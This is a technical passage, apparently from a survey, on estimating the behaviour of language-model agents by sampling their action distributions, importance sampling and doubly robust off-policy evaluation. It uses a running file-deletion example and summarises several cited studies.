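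The remaining option is to send the model the same prompt m times, run each answer through the parser and count the actions. With 1,024 calls, the standard error of an action's observed share is at most 1.6 percentage points. Rare actions are still measured poorly. For example, the 0.1% estimate for server D comes from a single call.

Using a fixed random seed is the same as taking m = 1. The single answer puts all the probability on one action, so agent A's recorded distribution is off by 0.10 or 0.90. Using many seeds in each state fixes this.

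It also nearly removes the bias that fixed seeds cause when an agent can return to a state. The agent that lists the folder again half of the time has a true harm probability of 0.02. If the evaluator samples its decision m times and solves the equations with the observed shares, the average result is

0.02 × (1 − 0.5ᵐ)

because the calculation goes wrong only when all m draws happen to be "list again". One draw gives 0.01 on average, and ten give 0.01998. If no episode can visit the same state twice and the evaluator samples each state independently, there is no bias at all.

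### Sampling the decisions and solving the environment

These estimates lead to a mixed method, which samples the agent and calculates the environment:

1. List the states that the agent can reach.
2. In each state, sample the agent's decision m times and record the share of each action.
3. Put these shares in place of π(a | s) and compute the value exactly, by backward induction or by solving the equations.

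In the file-deletion example, no harm can follow a check, so the estimate of A's harm probability is 0.2 times the observed share of immediate deletions. Its variance is

0.2² × 0.10 × 0.90/m = 0.0036/m

The variance from n whole episodes is 0.0196/n. The law of total variance explains the difference. Let X be 1 if an episode ends in harm, and let a be the agent's first action:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | a]) + E[Var(X | a)] = 0.0036 + 0.0160

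The second term comes from whether the folder was the only copy. The environment's description gives that probability as 20%, so estimating it by sampling only adds noise. Replacing a random result with its known average is called Rao-Blackwellisation, and it never increases the variance. Miller's advice to score a one-token answer by its probability applies the same idea to the model's randomness rather than the environment's.

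Agent B's variance falls to 0.0019/m. To have an 80% chance of detecting that B does harm half as often as A, the evaluator needs

m = 7.85 × (0.0036 + 0.0019)/0.01² ≈ 430

sampled decisions per agent, compared with about 2,300 whole episodes. Each decision is also cheaper than an episode, which usually contains two decisions and requires running the environment.

As in any exact calculation, an error in the environment's description carries over to the result, and sampling more decisions doesn't correct it. Running whole episodes in the real environment avoids this problem.

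### How errors spread over an episode

The sampled shares will be slightly wrong in every state, and these errors can add up over an agent's many decisions. Suppose that in every reachable state the estimated action distribution is within total variation distance e of the true one. How far can the estimated probability of an event be from its true probability after H steps?

Imagine running the true policy and the estimated policy side by side from the same starting state. While their histories are identical, one can draw their actions together so that they differ with probability at most e. For agents A and B, for example, one could draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and let each agent check if the number is below its own checking probability. The two would act differently only when the number fell between 0.90 and 0.95. Whenever the actions agree, the environment can give both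 policies the same response, so their histories stay identical. The chance that they separate at any of the H steps is therefore at most e + e + … + e = He. If they never separate, an event happens in both episodes or in neither. For any event E,

|P_true(E) − P_estimated(E)| ≤ He

The same holds for any score between 0 and 1. For a score between L and U, the error is at most (U − L)He, which follows from a lemma proved in *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026).

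This guarantee is often too weak to be useful. With 20 steps and an error of 0.01 per state, the estimated probability of harm could be off by as much as 0.20. Keeping it within 0.005 would require e = 0.00025. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every wrong action changes the outcome. The first-action probabilities of A and B differ by 0.05, but their probabilities of harm differ by only 0.01, because four out of five immediate deletions do no damage.

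Random sampling errors in different states also partly cancel, so the standard error is a better guide to their effect than the bound. The bound is more relevant to errors that have the same direction in every state, such as those from a wrong temperature or a slightly different version of the model. For instance, Flint and colleagues ran their open models in a compressed 4-bit form, so the probabilities they read may differ a little from those of the full models.

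### Which states to sample most

An error matters little in a state that the agent rarely reaches, or where every action leads to the same result. If the evaluator samples state s a total of m_s times, and no episode visits a state twice, it adds approximately

d(s)² × Var[Q(s, a)]/m_s

to the variance of the estimated value. Here d(s) is the probability that an episode reaches s, Q(s, a) is the expected score after taking action a there, and the variance is over the agent's own choice of action. For a fixed total number of samples, the variance is smallest when m_s is proportional to d(s)√Var[Q(s, a)].

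For A's harm probability, this rule puts every sample at the first decision, since nothing the agent does after a check can cause harm. For A's success probability, it puts nine times as many samples after the check as before it, because the first decision hardly affects success (0.9 after checking, 0.8 after deleting), whereas giving up after the check always means failure.

With that allocation, comparing A and B on success takes about 58,000 sampled decisions per agent. Sampling whole episodes instead would take 60,000 episodes, which contain about 116,000 decisions. For harm, the mixed method needs about a tenth as many decisions as sampling whole episodes. The mixed method helps most when the outcome depends heavily on known chance events in the environment, and much less when it depends on the agent's own choices.

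The evaluator doesn't know d(s) or Q(s, a) in advance and has to estimate them from a small first round of samples, which can miss rare actions. Twenty samples of agent A would contain no deletion about 12% of the time, and the rule would then assign no further samples to the one state that matters. A sensible precaution is to set a minimum number of samples for every state where an available action could lead to harm, even if the agent hasn't been seen taking it.

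### When whole episodes are better

Sampling whole episodes requires no list of states, and it visits common states more often than rare ones. The mixed method requires at least one sample, and preferably dozens, in every state that matters. For a memoryless agent in an environment with 1,000 states, taking 20 samples per state takes 20,000 prompts, as many as 1,000 episodes of 20 steps. For an agent that reads its whole history, the number of situations soon becomes too large to sample each one. In a test with three actions, Shihab and colleagues found that the number of reachable situations grew by a factor of 2.99 per step when the policy depended on the full history, but only in proportion to the number of steps when it depended on a finite state.

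Whether an agent's situations recur depends on the task. Vatsa and Eiers found that a short list of facts determined the next action on nearly all of Claude Opus 5.5's turns in telephone troubleshooting, but on only a small share of turns when an agent repaired SymPy, a mathematics library. Sampling state by state is plausible for tasks like troubleshooting, but for programming, sampling whole episodes is probably the only realistic choice.

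A compromise is to sample extra decisions only in the states that an episode visits. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) does this during training. The agent writes several responses in each state and executes the first, so its behaviour does not change. A learned model predicts where the other responses would have led. An evaluation built this way would depend on the accuracy of those predictions.

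### Studies of action distributions

Few researchers have measured a language model's action distribution state by state, and their sample sizes vary enormously.

| Study | Task | Situations | Data per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues | Agreeing on a word | 1,365 | Token probabilities |
| Shihab and colleagues | Customer-service workflow | 1,365 | Token probabilities |
| Gross and colleagues | Frozen Lake, taxi, stock market | 4 to 691 | One answer with a fixed seed |
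| Gu and colleagues | Choosing a server | 1 | 1,024 answers |
| Su and colleagues | Tower of Hanoi | Up to 6,561 | Moves in recorded games |

Flint and colleagues came closest to the ideal. Their agents repeatedly met in pairs and tried to choose the same one of two words, remembering up to five past meetings. Each meeting has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories. They read the model's probabilities for the two words at every memory and used the resulting table in place of the model. This let them simulate populations of thousands of agents and derive equations for the limit of an infinite population. The table's behaviour agreed closely with the models'. They also found that groups sometimes settled on a word that their members had individually disfavoured. They would have missed this if they had measured the probabilities only at the empty memory.

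Shihab and colleagues' workflow also happened to have 1,365 situations, because an episode could last up to six actions and four of the five available actions let it continue. From the probabilities of a small Qwen2.5 model, they calculated that it would complete the workflow validly in about 1.7 of 10,000 episodes. Sampled evaluation would need more than half a million episodes to estimate that figure with a standard error of 10% of its value.

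*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong with too few samples. Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, and estimated the models' policies by counting moves in the recorded games. As the number of disks rose, the estimated policies moved further from both the best policy and a random one. Su and colleagues concluded that the models were following fixed patterns.

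The counts may exaggerate this. With eight disks there are 3⁸ = 6,561 positions, and the shortest solution passes through only 256 of them, so many positions may have few or no recorded moves. A policy observed only once in a position always looks deterministic there. On the study's measure of distance from random play, which runs from 0 to 1, a random player seen once in each position would score about 0.46 instead of 0. The models also saw their full move history, so moves from the same position could come from different action distributions. The researchers ran no repeated trials and reported no error bars. Their finding that the models often looped is better evidence of fixed patterns, because it comes from repeated visits to the same position.

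## Importance sampling from another agent's episodes

An evaluator can sometimes use importance sampling to estimate the value of one agent, the target agent, from recorded episodes of another, the logging agent. The evaluator doesn't have to run the target agent, which is useful when episodes are expensive or when the target agent might do damage during the test.

### The estimator and its proof

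Let π be the target agent's policy and μ the logging agent's. The probability that the target produces a particular episode τ is

P_π(τ) = p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) × …

where p₀ is the probability of the starting state and hₜ is the history before action aₜ. The importance weight of an episode is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the logging agent:

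w(τ) = P_π(τ)/P_μ(τ) = [π(a₀ | h₀)/μ(a₀ | h₀)] × [π(a₁ | h₁)/μ(a₁ | h₁)] × …

The environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. An evaluator can therefore reweight file-deletion episodes without knowing that 20% of folders have no other copy. The estimate of the target's value is the weighted average of the recorded scores R(τ):

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(τᵢ) R(τᵢ)

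It is unbiased, because averaging over the episodes that the logging agent produces gives

Σ P_μ(τ) × [P_π(τ)/P_μ(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) R(τ) = V(π)

The sum on the left includes only episodes that the logging agent can produce, so it omits the scores of any others that the target can produce. The proof therefore needs coverage, meaning that the logging agent must give a positive probability to every action the target might take. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that systems with one decision per user often include a little random exploration so that their logs can be used this way.

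Missing coverage produces no error message. If the logging agent always checks for a backup, its logs contain no immediate deletions, so the estimate of agent A's harm probability is exactly 0 however many episodes there are. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which is about 1 when there is coverage. Here every weight is 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is the probability that A does something the logging agent never does.

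### Reweighting in both directions

To estimate B's harm probability from A's episodes, the evaluator gives each harmful episode a weight of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, the ratio of the two agents' probabilities of deleting immediately. Harm occurs in 2% of A's episodes, so the estimate averages 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is correct. Its variance per episode is

0.5² × 0.02 − 0.01² = 0.0049

Running B gives a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A's episodes are twice as informative about B's harm as B's own, because A makes the dangerous choice more often. When B's episodes are used to estimate A's harm, each harmful episode counts double and the variance is 2² × 0.01 − 0.02² = 0.0396, compared with 0.0196 from running A.

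| Value wanted | Episodes from | Variance with weights | Variance from running the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's harm | A | 0.0049 | 0.0099 |
| A's harm | B | 0.0396 | 0.0196 |
| B's success | A | 0.1215 | 0.0940 |
| A's success | B | 0.1353 | 0.0979 |

The same recorded episodes can thus be better than new ones for one score and worse for another.

Reweighting is even more useful for comparing the two agents. Each of A's harmful episodes adds 1 to A's count and 0.5 to B's, so the estimated difference also has a variance of 0.0049 per episode. By the standard power formula, about 385 episodes of A would be enough to detect that B does harm half as often, compared with about 2,300 episodes of each agent without weights. Reweighting needs fewer episodes because the evaluator already knows how often each agent deletes immediately and only has to estimate how often deletion does harm.

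### Other versions of the weight

Most variants of the estimator accept some bias in return for a smaller variance.

The per-decision version multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step at which the agent earned it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ w₀:ₜ rₜ

where w₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios from step 0 to step t. Later actions cannot affect an earlier reward, so the estimate remains unbiased and usually becomes less variable. For harm, the product stops growing at the first unsafe event. For a benchmark that scores only the end of the episode, there is no gain.

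The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂ = Σᵢ w(τᵢ) R(τᵢ) / Σᵢ w(τᵢ)

Dividing by the sum of the weights always keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest recorded scores, whereas ordinary importance sampling can return a success probability of 1.3. The division introduces a small bias that disappears as the number of episodes grows. It also hides missing coverage, because it rescales weights that average 0.90 so that they average 1.

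Clipping replaces every weight above a limit c with c. This prevents a few episodes from dominating the estimate, but it biases the estimate downward when scores can't be negative. With a limit of 1.5, the estimate of A's harm from B's episodes would average 0.015 instead of 0.02. This is unfortunate for safety because the largest weights belong to behaviour that is more common in the target than in the logs, and clipping understates the harm from that behaviour.

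Marginal importance sampling weights individual steps by how often each agent visits a state and takes an action there:

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a)/d_μ(s, a) = [d_π(s)/d_μ(s)] × [π(a | s)/μ(a | s)]

Here d is the share of an agent's steps spent in a state, or in a state and action together. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) introduced an estimator of this type, which removes the long product because two agents can reach the same state by different routes. The target's visit frequencies have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates cause bias. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) uses the same factorisation. If the action probabilities are known, only the ratio of state visits needs to be estimated. If the agent reads its whole transcript and the evaluator treats each history as a state, the marginal weight is still the long product, so the estimator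 has no advantage.

### How the variance grows with length

Suppose that an agent faces the choice between checking and deleting at every step. With A as the logging agent and B as the target, the mean squared weight of one decision is

0.90 × (0.95/0.90)² + 0.10 × (0.05/0.10)² = 1.0278

The decisions are independent, so the mean squared weights multiply. The product is 3.9 after 50 steps and about 240 after 200. With B as the logging agent, the factor is 1.0526 per step, which gives 13 after 50 steps and about 28,500 after 200.

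The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted episodes. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with slightly outdated data, gives the usual formula:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)²/Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single episode dominates. For large n it is roughly n divided by the mean of the squared weights, so 1,000 of A's episodes are equivalent to about 250 of B's after 50 steps and about four after 200.

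This figure doesn't depend on the scores, so it can mislead for rare events. For a single decision, it implies that B's episodes are 95% as good as A's own, but they are only half as good for estimating A's harm. It can also be highest when the episodes give the evaluator the least information. Twenty episodes of B contain no immediate deletion about 36% of the time. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 20, the maximum, and the estimate of A's harm is 0.

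Jiang and Xie call the exponential growth the "curse of horizon" and illustrate it with an environment that has one state and two actions. If the logging agent picks at random and the target always picks the same action, only one in 2⁵⁰ episodes of 50 steps has a weight above zero. Yet a few dozen recorded steps would be enough to learn what each action does. Marginal weights make use of such steps, and because there is only one state, no weight exceeds 2, however long the episode.

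### Why language agents are a hard case

An agent's episode may contain thousands of tokens, and an evaluator who multiplies token probabilities treats each token as a decision. Even if two versions of a model are so similar that the mean squared weight is only 1.001 per token, the product reaches about 150 after 5,000 tokens and 22,000 after 10,000.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with importance sampling on four agent benchmarks. The importance weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and estimates of scores between 0 and 1 could fluctuate by 10²⁰ or more. The estimator's rankings of versions of a target agent that differed in how often they acted at random had an average correlation of −0.61 with the true rankings, which is worse than guessing. Over long episodes, the self-normalised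 version of the estimator in effect returned the score of a single episode.

The test conditions were harsher than those assumed in the theory, because the logging agents always chose their most likely token. This gave every other action a probability of zero, which violates the coverage assumption. Liu and colleagues used the models' token probabilities in place of the actual logging probabilities.

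Knowing the target's exact probabilities does not solve the problem of long episodes. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose among 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses every four hours, and evaluated it on the records of 500 hospital patients. They could read the model's probability for each combination, and they clipped every step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20. The effective sample size was 2.1 for the untrained model and 1.9 for their full system, with 89% and 47% of the ratios clipped, respectively. Even small differences from the doctors' probabilities were enough to make the effective sample size this low. A simple network that imitated the doctors needed clipping on only 0.19% of steps, but its effective sample size was still 2.5. A second network with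 the same architecture supplied the doctors' probabilities, so some of the mismatch was between two models of the same behaviour.

Shorter episodes help only if the agents are similar. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), each episode is a single decision in which the target picks the best of N answers from the logging model. Even so, on 3,973 mathematics problems, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

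Old logs rarely include action probabilities. If the provider still offers that version of the model, the evaluator can query the logging agent again at each recorded history, but the denominator of the importance weight is then an estimate. If the true probability is 0.05, the estimate from twenty queries will often be 0 or 0.10. The parser can also change the action. In one household task that Liu and colleagues examined, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." and the program executed "go to cabinet 1". The weight should not use the model's probability of writing the second phrase. If both agents have the same parser, the weight can use the probability of the text the model wrote; otherwise it needs the full probability of the executed action.

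Changing the scaffold can invalidate the method entirely. If the new scaffold adds a tool, the old logs cannot contain calls to it. A scaffold that displays longer extracts from each file changes the observations, so their probabilities no longer cancel in the importance weights.

Differences between models can be just as damaging. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) paused two small Qwen3 models partway through software tasks, rebuilt the environment, and let either the same model or the other one continue. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the other model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. When the same model continued, the figure was 35% for one model and 6% for the other. All runs used temperature 0, so the results show that the models' most likely actions differ, not that the recorded actions have zero probability under the other model.

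The experiment also tested the common shortcut of predicting a switched agent's result, without weights, from the second model's own log on the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. There were only five such cases because these models solved at most 3% of the tasks. But the problem is general, because after a different action, the rest of the recorded episode would not have happened.

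Comparing models by their ratings in logs from real use can also be unreliable when users choose the model. If people send their hardest questions to the stronger model, the ratings partly reflect how hard the questions were. Importance weights correct for this only if the logs contain everything that influenced both the choice and the rating. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment and a simulator that runs each model on stored prompts are enough to identify the models' values. In their design, the large log only makes the estimates more precise.

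### Weights on decisions instead of tokens

Suppose that two agents check for a backup equally often, but one writes "check backup" and the other writes "look for a backup". Weights computed from token probabilities would nearly all be close to zero or very large, while the weight computed from action probabilities is exactly 1. The ratio for an action is the average of the ratios for all the texts that lead to it, and averaging can't increase the mean squared weight. This is simple when later choices depend only on past actions and observations. If the agent also rereads its earlier reasoning, the evaluator has to average over that reasoning too.

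Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied weights to the decisions of a deployed agent. Seven students discussed their health data with it and rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae reduced each reply to a choice of tool (web search, code, email or none) and a choice between concise and detailed. The weight of a reply was the product of the ratios for these two choices. They clipped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, and used the self-normalised estimator for tool results and engagement. For user ratings, they combined the weights with a predictive model.

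An agent that always used a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. An agent that never used one scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198. The intervals overlap, and the order reverses when the score leaves out user ratings and the adjustment for health literacy, with 0.328 for never using a tool and 0.229 for always using one. The estimates also suggested that constant tool use harmed users with low health literacy and high confidence. Seven people divided into four groups are too few to establish this harm, but the result is a reason to check such users in a larger study.

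The logging probabilities are another weak point. The system had not recorded them, so Ozolcer and Bae fitted a model to the agent's past choices. The model's average calibration error for the choice of tool was 0.157, three times the difference between agents A and B in their probability of deleting immediately.

The weights stayed small mainly because Ozolcer and Bae treated every reply as a separate decision. They explicitly claim only per-turn values, meaning the effect of changing one reply in the conversations that took place. An agent that used a tool in every reply would have had different conversations.

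### New episodes where coverage is thin

When the logs lack something that the target does, the evaluator has to collect new data. Running the target itself is the obvious way, but it spends most of the new episodes on behaviour that the logs already cover. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, calculate which extra episodes, or probes, would be most useful. Let d(s, a) be the target's visit frequencies and q(s, a) those of the logs and probes combined. Their method chooses the probes that minimise

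Ψ(q) = Σ d(s, a)²/q(s, a) = 1 + χ²

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of frequencies. Ψ is also the mean squared marginal weight. It equals 1 when the frequencies match and grows without limit as q approaches zero anywhere the target goes.

A probe can't visit states in arbitrary proportions, since it has to reach each one through the environment. The method therefore imposes a flow constraint on the probe's visit frequencies x:

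Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_(s′, a′) x(s′, a′) T(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the time spent in state s, and the right side counts starts and arrivals there, with later steps discounted by γ. In the file-deletion example, the constraint rules out a probe that gives up after a check more often than it checks. The transition probabilities and the target's visit frequencies are unknown, so the method estimates them from the logs, then alternates between running probes and updating the estimates. The experiments used three rounds.

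Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 episodes from B and wants to estimate A's harm probability. About 50 of them contain an immediate deletion, while 1,000 episodes of A would contain about 100. Adding 56 probes that always delete immediately raises the share of deletions to 10%, which matches A and brings Ψ down to 1. The standard error falls from 0.63 to 0.41 percentage points, whereas running A itself for 56 episodes would reduce it only to 0.60. The probes would also destroy the only copies of about 11 folders, so they should be run in a sandbox. If the evaluator only wants to estimate harm, even more deletions would make the estimate more precise, which is why some proposals are designed to provoke rare failures.

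Li and colleagues tested the method in a 15-cell grid, in the game LunarLander, and in a driving simulator with traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated value in one setting of each test.

| Test | Logged episodes | New episodes | Logs only | Adding runs of the target | Adding designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
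| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Waymo data | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

In Gridworld the true value was 3.0, so the logs alone were nearly useless, but five probes made them informative. Per-decision weights did even worse there than marginal ones, with an error of 41 in one setting, although episodes lasted only 20 steps. On the driving data they were so unstable that the researchers left them out of the results table. In LunarLander the true value was about 14, so an error of 4.9 after 200 probes was still large.

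The method's advantage over running the target shrinks as the number of new episodes grows, and in a few settings it disappears. With 500 logged driving scenarios and 100 new ones, running the target gave the smaller error. The main comparisons also omit the simplest alternative, ignoring the logs and averaging the scores from the target's new episodes. The evidence for the method comes more from these experiments than from its theory. In the Gridworld settings, the paper's error bound for the repeated procedure exceeds a billion, while the observed squared errors were mostly below 0.1.

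None of these tests used a language agent. The method needs a manageable list of states. The experiments used 15 cells in Gridworld, 160 clusters of similar states in LunarLander and 40 clusters in the driving test. For a language agent, telephone troubleshooting might have a manageable list of states, but programming probably would not.

For tasks without such a list, an evaluator can restart the target from a recorded point where coverage is poor. Zhang notes that this requires restoring the full state and specifying which agent continues the episode. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) adds that the log must accurately record each decision's probability of being selected for replay. Restoring the state is often feasible for software tasks. Gonuguntla rebuilt 707 of 708 interrupted episodes exactly by repeating the recorded commands. The target's actions after the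 restart need no weights, so the product of weights includes only the steps before the restart.

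## Doubly robust estimators and control variates

Importance sampling reweights recorded episodes without needing a model of the environment, but the weights can make the estimate extremely noisy. Fitting a predictive model to the records avoids the weights but makes the estimate depend on the model. A doubly robust estimator takes the model's prediction and corrects it using weighted episodes.

### The direct method

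In the direct method, the evaluator fits a model to the logging agent's episodes and computes the target agent's value in that model, by backward induction or by simulating episodes. The model can describe the environment's transitions or predict Q(s, a), the expected score after action *a* in state *s* if the target agent makes all later choices. Fitted Q-evaluation learns Q by regression, repeatedly fitting it to the reward plus the value of the next state, which is estimated from the latest predictions.

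The estimate contains no importance weights, so its variance stays low even in long episodes, but it can be biased. Suppose a model of the file-deletion task records whether the agent deleted the folder, but not whether it checked first. In agent A's episodes, 2.2% of deletions do harm (0.02/0.91). The model applies this rate to agent B, which deletes the folder in 90.5% of its episodes. The resulting harm probability for B is 0.0199, twice the true value and almost the same as A's. More episodes would make the evaluator more confident in this estimate without correcting it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the data generally don't reveal how large this bias is.

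### The doubly robust estimator

Jiang and Li's estimator works backwards through a recorded episode:

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ)/μ(aₜ | sₜ) is the importance ratio for one step, Q̂ is the fitted model, and V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) weighted by the target agent's action probabilities. The calculation starts from V_DR(H) = 0 after the last step and ends with V_DR(0), which the evaluator averages over all episodes. The bracketed term is the difference between what followed the recorded action and what the model predicted.

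The estimator is unbiased if either the weights or the model is correct. To prove this, assume that V_DR(t+1) has the correct mean, V(sₜ₊₁), as it does at the end of the episode. Then rₜ + V_DR(t+1) has mean Q(sₜ, aₜ), and the bracket has mean Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ).

If the weights are right, averaging over the logging agent's actions gives

V̂(s) + Σ_a μ(a | s) [π(a | s)/μ(a | s)] [Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)] = V̂(s) + V(s) − V̂(s) = V(s)

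and the model cancels out. If the model is right, the bracket has mean zero, and multiplying it by a wrong weight still gives zero. Only V̂(s) remains, and it equals V(s). In both cases V_DR(t) has the correct mean, so the argument can be repeated back to step 0.

Even with correct weights, the estimator needs coverage. The evaluator also has to fit the model on different episodes from those used to correct it. If a flexible model had memorised the outcome of each episode, the bracket would correct nothing. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the data into parts, computing the estimate on each part with a model fitted on the others, and averaging the results.

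### The correction as a control variate

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same estimator without the recursion:

V_DR = Σₜ w₀:ₜ rₜ − Σₜ [w₀:ₜ Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) − w₀:ₜ₋₁ V̂(sₜ)]

where w₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step *t*, and the empty product before step 0 is 1. The first sum is the per-decision importance sampling estimate. The second has mean zero whatever the model predicts, because averaging ρₜQ̂ over the logging agent's actions gives V̂. It is a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that the evaluator subtracts to reduce the variance.

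In the file-deletion example, the control variate corrects for an unusual number of immediate deletions. A thousand of A's episodes should contain about 100. If they contain 120, importance sampling will probably overestimate B's harm. The 20 extra deletions each have a weight of 0.5 and a predicted danger of 0.2, so the control variate subtracts 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 harms from the weighted total.

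### Estimating B's harm from A's episodes

The table shows what happens when the model or the weights are wrong. The true danger of deleting immediately is 0.2, the correct weight is 0.5, and B's true harm probability is 0.01. An evaluator who believes A deletes immediately 20% of the time, when the true rate is 10%, would use a weight of 0.25.

| Estimator | Danger in the model | Weight on a deletion | Average estimate | Variance per episode |
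|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | – | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0049 |
| Direct method | 0.1 | – | 0.0050 | 0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0040 |
| Doubly robust | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0042 |
| Doubly robust | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| Doubly robust | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.0011 |

The direct method has no variance here because the evaluator fitted the model beforehand. When both parts are wrong, the bias for a single decision is

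Σ_a μ(a | s) [ρ̂(a) − ρ(a)] [Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)]

where ρ̂ is the weight that the evaluator used. Two small errors therefore produce a very small bias. In the last row, two errors of 50% leave an error of 25%.

A large error in the weights can make the doubly robust estimate worse than the direct method's. If the evaluator believed that A deletes immediately only 2% of the time, the weight would be 2.5. With the model that halves the danger, the doubly robust estimate would then average 0.03, while the direct method would give 0.005.

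With correct weights, a perfect model lowers the variance only from 0.0049 to 0.0040. The remaining variance is 0.10 × 0.5² × 0.16, where 0.16 is the variance of whether an immediate deletion destroys the only copy. The estimator doesn't remove this randomness in the environment. If the model understates the probability of destruction by half, the variance rises by only 0.0002, so about 95% of it still comes from the environment. Exact evaluation removes this part by using the known probability of 20%. An evaluator who is certain of that probability has no reason to add a correction from recorded episodes.

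The gain is much larger when the noise comes from the agents' own choices. Importance sampling estimates B's success probability from A's episodes with a variance of 0.1215. Most of this variance comes from the agent sometimes giving up after a check, an action with a known probability. The sequential estimator with a perfect model removes that part and leaves a variance of 0.0040. By the standard power formula, about 1,300 of A's episodes would then be enough to detect the half-point difference in success between A and B, while sampled evaluation would need about 60,000 episodes of each agent. The estimator requires exact action probabilities for both agents at both decisions.

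For agents that read their whole transcript, a better estimator can reduce variance only so far. Jiang and Li prove that when every history is a separate state and nothing else is known about the environment, no unbiased estimator has lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect model. That variance still depends on the squared weights. In the earlier example of 200 decisions, with A as the logging agent and B as the target, the mean squared weight was about 240, so chance events in the environment near the end of the episode would add about 240 times as much variance as they would if the evaluator ran B itself.

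### Weighted and blended versions

Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator divides each step's weights by their sum over all episodes, as self-normalised importance sampling does, and has the same kind of bias. With a single episode, every weight is 1, so the estimator estimates the logging agent's value instead of the target's.

In their simulations, this version had lower errors than the other estimators that used importance weights, but it did not always beat the direct method. In one small environment, built so that the model could not represent the true process, the direct method's error stopped falling while the weighted estimator's continued to fall. In another environment, the model quickly became accurate, and the direct method did better because the weights only added noise.

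Their blended estimator, MAGIC, is designed to get the better result in both cases. It uses weighted episodes for the first *j* steps and the model for the rest. It does this for several values of *j*, then averages the results with the weights that give the lowest estimated squared error. The bias is hard to estimate because it depends on the value the evaluator wants to know, so MAGIC estimates it by how far each result lies outside a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. With little data that interval is wide, so MAGIC relies mostly on low-variance results. It usually came close to the better of the two methods, and it beat both when the model was unreliable only early in the episode.

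Other doubly robust estimators use marginal weights instead of the long product of ratios. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines such weights with a value model, and its estimate is accurate if either the weights or the model is accurate. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, learn the weights by repeated fitting and prove an error bound based on the product of the errors in the weights and the value model.

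### A world model for language agents

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of these methods on language agents. Their own method is a direct method that uses a learned world model to predict how the environment will respond. The model converts each observation into a short list of numbers. After the target agent chooses an action, a diffusion model starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps to predict the next observation. The agent reads the prediction and acts again. A separate part of the model predicts the reward, and the estimate is the average over 32 or 64 simulated episodes.

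Liu and colleagues also steer each prediction towards observations that make the target agent likely to take actions similar to those in the logs. This steering can cause bias, because a real environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which agent will act next. The paper's proof that steering reproduces the target agent's episodes exactly, given a perfect model, omits a factor for the logging agent's action probabilities. In practice, steering helped with ranking, and removing it lowered the rank correlation on one benchmark from 0.90 to 0.30.

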